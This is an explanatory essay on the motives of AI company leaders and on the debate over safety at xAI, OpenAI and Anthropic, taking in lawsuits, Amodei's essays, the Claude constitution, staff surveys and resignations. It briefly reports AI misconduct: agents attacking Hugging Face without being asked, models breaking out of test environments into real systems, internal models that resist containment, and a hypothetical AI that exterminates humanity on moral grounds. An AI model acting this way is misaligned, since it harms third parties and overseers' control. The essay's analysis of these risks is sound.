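Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Musk told the jury nobody seeking a profit should have control of AI, because nothing else would prevent it from "killing us all". OpenAI's lawyer asked whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, and whether xAI, which Musk had launched for profit in 2023, suffered from the same risk. Musk said yes to both. When asked why he had not made xAI a charity, he said that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial,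 which is true but is a defense OpenAI could also use.

### Michael Druggan and the number 10¹⁰⁰

xAI dismissed Michael Druggan, a supporter of the worthy successor idea, in July 2025. His argument that it would be selfish to block an AI with 10¹⁰⁰ times a human's moral significance is worth working through, because it seems to justify almost any risk.

The usual way to compare risky choices is by expected value. *Empire of AI* (2025) explains that one multiplies the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be, and notes that this can lead to counterintuitive thinking. Count one human as 1, so that everybody alive comes to about 8 × 10⁹. Suppose that some project will certainly kill them all but has a probability p of producing Druggan's AI. The project then looks worthwhile if

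p × 10¹⁰⁰ > 8 × 10⁹, or p > 8 × 10⁻⁹¹.

That is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 299 times in a row. Nobody could show that the probability of anything like this AI was lower than that, so the calculation would favour going ahead whatever the evidence about safety.

Druggan did not make this calculation and may not accept it, since he has said he does not want extinction. But he also thinks superintelligence is worth the risk, and his number implies no obvious limit on how much risk is acceptable.

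Many people would conclude that the reasoning has gone wrong. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying, but if the number is large enough, paying has the higher expected value, so anyone who follows the expected value rule will hand over money to whoever makes the most extravagant threat.

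The rule doesn't even reliably favour Druggan's side. If a more patient civilisation might build an AI worth 10¹⁰¹, and rushing would ruin its chance, then the rule favours patience whenever its probability of success is more than a tenth of p. When both probabilities might be around 10⁻⁹⁰, no one can say which is larger, so the calculation can't help anyone choose between rushing and patience.

The number is also hard to take seriously. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the AI used all of them, each atom would still have to matter as much as 10²⁰ people.

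One could repair the calculation by limiting how much a single being can matter. If one being could matter at most as much as a trillion people, the project would need a chance of success above 0.8%, so evidence about its chances would be relevant again. One could also ignore probabilities below some threshold. Either limit looks arbitrary, and some philosophers, such as Hayden Wilkinson, have defended following expected value even when the chances are tiny. Most of us would accept a very slightly smaller chance of a vastly larger benefit. If we keep accepting such trades, we end up with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to refuse one of the trades. This is a real difficulty for the critics, but it concerns how to compare gambles. It doesn't give Druggan permission to gamble with other people's lives, just as a surgeon may not kill a patient for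 his organs even when the expected benefit outweighs the harm.

Nobody seems to have reported that Druggan neglected a safety task or that his opinions affected what he built. According to TechIssuesToday, he said the separation came from posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Musk had once promised to pay the legal bills of anyone whose employer treated them unfairly for posting on his platform. xAI may have dismissed Druggan just because it disliked embarrassing posts, rather than because it would not employ people who were indifferent to human survival. Five months earlier another engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, had resigned after xAI told him to delete a post or lose his job, and that post had nothing to do with human survival; it ranked xAI's unreleased model against competitors. In the month of Druggan's dismissal, the company was already apologising for violent and antisemitic posts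 by its chatbot, Grok.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Two months after Druggan left, xAI dismissed another engineer, Devin Kim, who sued in a California state court in June 2026. He alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was failing to put safety first while developing Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He says the company fired him shortly before he was due to present on the subject to its leaders.

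These are one party's claims. An employee can raise good objections and also be bad at his job, and the timing might be a coincidence. But if a court finds that Kim is right, xAI removed one man for caring too little about human survival and another for caring too much about safety. A company might remove both if it mainly wanted to avoid trouble, but it would have no reason to remove the second if it mainly wanted to protect humanity.

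Grok's record makes Kim's complaint easier to believe, but it doesn't prove that the complaint is why he lost his job. Axios notes that the chatbot has posted racist messages and produced sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children. These failures are far less serious than human extinction, but a careful company would presumably try to prevent such failures first.

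### Humanity as a bootloader

Musk was plainly expressing a fear when he tweeted in August 2014, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and loads its operating system, which then takes over. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes the tweet.

On 5 October 2026 Musk again used the phrase "biological bootloader", writing that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and said the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his real views. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, said Musk had claimed we were building a successor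 species and had also suggested that AI models deserve moral concern.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk had recast his old warning but kept his concerns about safety. The circumstances slightly support this reading. President Trump had just ordered that artificial intelligence be renamed "Super Intelligence", and the day before, Musk had announced that he preferred the term and would rename one of his companies to match, according to Pearl (2026), in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*. A fan then pointed out that Musk had been using the term since 2014, and Musk was probably replying with a joke about his own old tweet. His rocket company had also recently bought xAI, so he had a commercial reason to connect superintelligence with the stars.

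In the post, Musk describes success without mentioning anything good happening to people, and in 2014 he had hoped that humans would not be a bootloader. The post also resembles what Page said in Napa about spreading digital life through the galaxy. Musk doesn't say that people will disappear, and a real bootloader stays on the disk and runs again the next time the computer starts. One flippant post is poor evidence that he has changed sides, but if Page had said the same thing to him in 2015, Musk would probably have taken it as proof that Page was dangerous.

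### Whether a pro-human motive made the work careful

Musk's concern for humanity did lead to some caution. He pledged money for safety research in 2015, when few rich people took the subject seriously. OpenAI's founders also planned from the start to require their board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity.

Musk's stated motive poorly explains what he did after that. By Brockman's account, he set safety aside in 2018 because he was behind. Five years later he started xAI with the profit motive he had warned against. The judge in Oakland found it "ironic" that he was creating a company "in the exact space" despite the risks his lawyers wanted to describe to the jury. In August 2026 he was still giving reasons why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, although Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*,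 could not make sense of the latest one.

We can't infer from Musk alone how founders' motives relate to safety in general. A fair test would compare xAI with companies whose founders say less about saving humanity. Page's example adds little evidence, since nobody has traced a safety decision at Google to his views on digital life. But Musk's example suggests why a sincere wish to protect people might not make someone careful. He believed that humanity would be in danger if the wrong person built AGI first, and he seems to have thought that nearly everyone else was the wrong person. To someone who believes that, time spent on safety tests gives Google or OpenAI a chance to build it first.

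## Anthropic and the case for building what one fears

Dario Amodei, who presented Josh Achiam with the golden jackass, helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of its early language models. He left at the end of 2020 and, like Musk, went on to compete with OpenAI. In 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common claim that he left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to carry out your own with people you trust. He was running a competitor by then, which gave him a reason to make the split sound principled.

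There is better evidence for what Amodei wanted from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that he began as a biologist, hoping to treat diseases that had affected him and his family, and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), adds that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. Because Amodei worked in biology first, he can't have invented his interest in curing disease to justify running an AI company, though that interest may not explain everything he has done since.

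### What Amodei wants AI to fix

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for weeks and runs as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system that CRISPR comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as fast. He doubts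 they could come a hundred times as fast, because cells take time to grow and experiments have to be done in sequence.

This is a reasonable guess, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. CRISPR now looks like an obvious missed opportunity, but we forget the ideas that looked equally promising in the 1980s and led nowhere. The people who make repeated discoveries may also have the best-equipped laboratories.

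Amodei hopes advanced AI will end most cancer and mental illness and extend lifespans to about 150 years. After that, people might live as long as they want, so his motives include transcendence too. But he places copying minds into computers outside the period he discusses, and he dislikes hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

For poor countries his "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year. Sub-Saharan Africa's output per person is about $2,000, and ten years of such growth would multiply it by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. That gives roughly $12,400, close to China's level when he wrote. (He says this would take five to ten years, but five would only bring it to about $5,000.)

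Many of the failings he wants to correct are human ones, including corruption among officials, bias among judges, governments' failure to deliver the services they owe people, and ordinary bad temper. An AI coach might help people become better versions of themselves, and an AI that understood the rules could get citizens everything the law entitles them to. He suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match East Asia's best years of growth. Yet he says he isn't proposing to replace judges, and he doesn't think governments should hand their economic policy to a machine, so the AI finance ministers would presumably advise human ones.

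In one passage he comes close to looking down on people. He worries that those "least able to make good decisions" will refuse technologies that would improve their decisions, and so fall further behind. But he doesn't think coercing them would be ethical. He would rather improve their understanding of science, perhaps with help from AI.

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to decide how powerful AI enters the world. It would secure its supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and build overwhelming military strength, then offer to share the benefits with countries that support it. Citizens of the excluded countries would have no say, though many have little say in their own governments either. The plan also requires the coalition to scale up quickly, which is in some tension with being careful. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves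 from their own AI*, Amodei added in his next long essay that democracies should avoid any use of AI that would make them resemble the autocracies they oppose.

### The danger of a misanthropic machine

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay about what could go wrong, Amodei says he believes deeply in "humanity's spirit and its nobility", but he isn't sure that our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei is a reformer who mostly wants to fix the faults of institutions.

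He lists five dangers, including terrorists who misuse AI and rulers who use it to seize power. The first is that the AI itself might turn on us. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AIs seek power, because models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from human writing. But he thinks training can go wrong in many stranger ways. For example, a model might take moral ideas to extremes and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals or have driven species to extinction.

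This closely resembles Eric Dietrich's ecological charge. But Dietrich trusted a moral machine to judge us fairly, while Amodei worries that a machine might sincerely reach a verdict like Dietrich's and act on it.

Anthropic addresses this worry in its constitution for Claude, a document describing the character and values it wants the model to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, and to put this above its broader ethical judgement for now. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being corrected or switched off. The reason given is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, which would make it a poor judge of whether humans should overrule it.

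The constitution also forbids Claude from manipulating people. Claude may change their minds with evidence and sound argument, but it should also help them reason for themselves, and it should present contested political questions even-handedly. These rules answer part of the worry about using AI to persuade people who would rather do without it. But they describe only what Anthropic intends, and Amodei himself reports that its models have misbehaved in tests. When Claude's overseers disagree about safety, the constitution gives the final decision to Anthropic's official processes.

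### The argument for building it first

Amodei says that the lack of easy answers about the risks made him wonder whether he should work in AI at all. His answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Several companies and countries are able to build powerful AI, so somebody will.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how its makers train, test and restrain it.
3. A careful company at the front can influence its rivals and the law.
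4. So careful people should build it, and should try to stay near the front.

Amodei calls the third step the "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

His first pacing essay offers a small test. In September 2026 he promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Sam Altman replied that this was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same, as quoted in the blogger Manton Reece's post *Pacing the Frontier* (not the employees' petition of the same title).

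An earlier episode had the opposite result. When Anthropic fell out with the American Defense Department over military uses of Claude, the department stopped using the model and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Rivals seem to copy a good practice when it requires fairly little sacrifice, but not when it means turning down a contract.

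### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

Amodei says that a company at the front of the field has more power to pull others towards good practice, but he admits that its progress also pushes them to move faster. Critics add that he had already done much to speed up the field before he founded Anthropic, through his work on GPT-3, which led to ChatGPT.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's example cuts the industry's risk of catastrophe by a quarter, but that its competition raises the risk by a tenth for each year it speeds up the arrival of powerful AI. If powerful AI arrives three years sooner, the risk is multiplied by 0.75 × 1.1³, which is almost exactly 1, so the two effects roughly cancel out. If it arrives only a few months sooner, the bargain is a good one. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Amodei doesn't provide them when he says that the company's record "validates the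 overall strategy".

The first step is also partly self-fulfilling, since each company's work gives the others a reason to think that AGI is coming anyway. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would deprive people of the benefits and might leave authoritarian states to build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. This criticism seems fair for the opening of the second pacing essay, though *Adolescence* does argue against the view that disaster is inevitable.

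Amodei used to think that slowing AI development made little sense. In 2023, he writes, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers couldn't have learned much from the extra time. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked. He now wants governments and companies to limit the pace together. His reasons are specific and recent, so his change of mind looks more like a response to evidence than a pose, but this is also a convenient time for the leading company to propose limits.

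### Money and power

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, stresses that convenience in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race. When Amodei wrote, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a $30 trillion market and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026), Albergotti suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. On that view, a slowdown would suit the companies' finances.

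Anthropic's supporters can point to money it has given up. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic declines to sell to Chinese companies even though doing so would be profitable. Its quarrel with the Pentagon also cost it government business. But Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* notes that Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Since the refusal also won customers, it says little about the company's motives. Amodei does acknowledge the temptation of money. In an essay that Quartz interprets as partly a way of positioning Anthropic, he calls the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

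Karpf's larger complaint is that Amodei should not have so much power, even if his concern is sincere. Sun describes Anthropic as a bet that a company far enough ahead can make decisions on principle. In practice, she says, these can be Amodei's personal principles, for instance about whether anyone may use a model for mass surveillance. People who like his principles may find that reassuring, but they would presumably like the arrangement less if somebody else ran the company, and people outside the company have no vote on its decisions.

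Anthropic's polling suggests the public shares Amodei's hopes but doesn't want AI companies to govern themselves. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose any other hope. Only 15% trusted AI companies to manage the AI they make, and 71% wanted regulation.

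Amodei replies that he doesn't want the companies to decide alone either. He wrote in 2024 that it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world single-handedly, and he now proposes laws that would require audits, resident evaluators and limits on speed. Max Tegmark, who watched Page and Musk argue in Napa, thinks the companies waited far too long to seek such laws. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed earlier to turn their voluntary promises into law.

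### What the staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and the public largely the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of these staff, and 5% of American workers, thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work.

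A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), lists samples of 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. According to the summary, the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, and the median employee's answers implied American economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the median adult.

The staff may expect more from AI because they see unreleased models, because people with high expectations apply to work there, or because they own shares. Their expectations don't look foolish so far. By late November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

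These answers show that the staff expect AI to be powerful, but not whether they expect it to be good. In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. An employee who expects AI to be powerful may well expect it to do a great deal of harm, so the survey's headline figure doesn't show whether employees are enthusiastic or frightened.

### A resignation and a debate

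Jacob Coxon, who feared advanced AI, left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026, expecting it to take more care, and resigned on 8 September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, which warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added that this was not marketing, and that senior people tone down in public what they say in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon also called on other employees to rethink their work.

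His main criticism is of the central argument for building first. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic is racing to build advanced AI first because it believes it is the only responsible lab. Musk similarly distrusted nearly everybody else and so wanted to go faster. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. But a company's example won't have much influence unless the company stays near the front, which looks a lot like racing.

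Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab*, reports Coxon's claim that neither company is acting responsibly. Yet eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon doesn't believe Anthropic is currently cutting corners on safety. The two statements are consistent if he thinks that joining the race is irresponsible, however careful the company. He argues that even a conscientious company could one day come under pressure to take bigger risks to keep up. eWeek also reports that Anthropic ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index with a C+, but got a D+ for existential safety, the same as OpenAI.

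Another researcher, Marks, gave a similar account, according to Fortune (2026). He said that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If he is right about senior staff, people don't simply stop worrying as they advance, though worried employees may be more likely to stay and get promoted at a company founded out of concern about AI.

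*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, because those models have been very hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Mills doesn't count how many hold each view and mostly doesn't separate the two companies, so her report shows a serious dispute but not which side is larger at Anthropic.

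An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company may hold back even when it costs money. The first point is a good one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed in August a "Model 2" that it used heavily inside the company but had no plans to release. Such a model can't help a stranger build a weapon, but it could still sabotage the research it is helping with.

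### Care and risk together

A strong belief in the benefits of AI could make someone impatient with safety work, since every delay postpones the cures AI might bring. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI would prevent all of those deaths, a six-week delay would mean about 7 million more deaths. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who believes in both the cures and the danger therefore has reason to accept long delays, provided they reduce the danger.

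Anthropic's record contains both care and risk. According to an Atlas Daily headline, the company rewrote its safety pledge in early 2026 and would race rivals rather than delay risky AI. That August, OpenAI slowed the release of a model because of its hacking abilities, while Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this reversed the companies' usual roles. Weeks later, with its share sale approaching, Anthropic updated its models in response to complaints that they cost too much and refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Over the summer, both companies had admitted that their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems, and Fortune (2026) reports that both paused some evaluations while they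 added safeguards.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. One would expect this difference from a company that thinks waiting is right but is afraid to wait long alone. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so the delays don't seem to have cost its investors anything yet.

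Strong beliefs about AI matter most when Anthropic's staff have to judge their own models. In early 2026 the company needed to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher, because it considered a model that couldn't to pose very little risk of automating research. Most of the tests had become too easy for the model. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, one of whom never directly answered a key question. People who expect rapid progress might be good judges because they are quick to notice a dangerous ability, but they might also have become so used to impressive machines that they require too much of a model before considering it dangerous.

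Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would persuade him. Some of the insiders Mills describes already want the training to end, and they have presumably seen much of the same evidence as Amodei.
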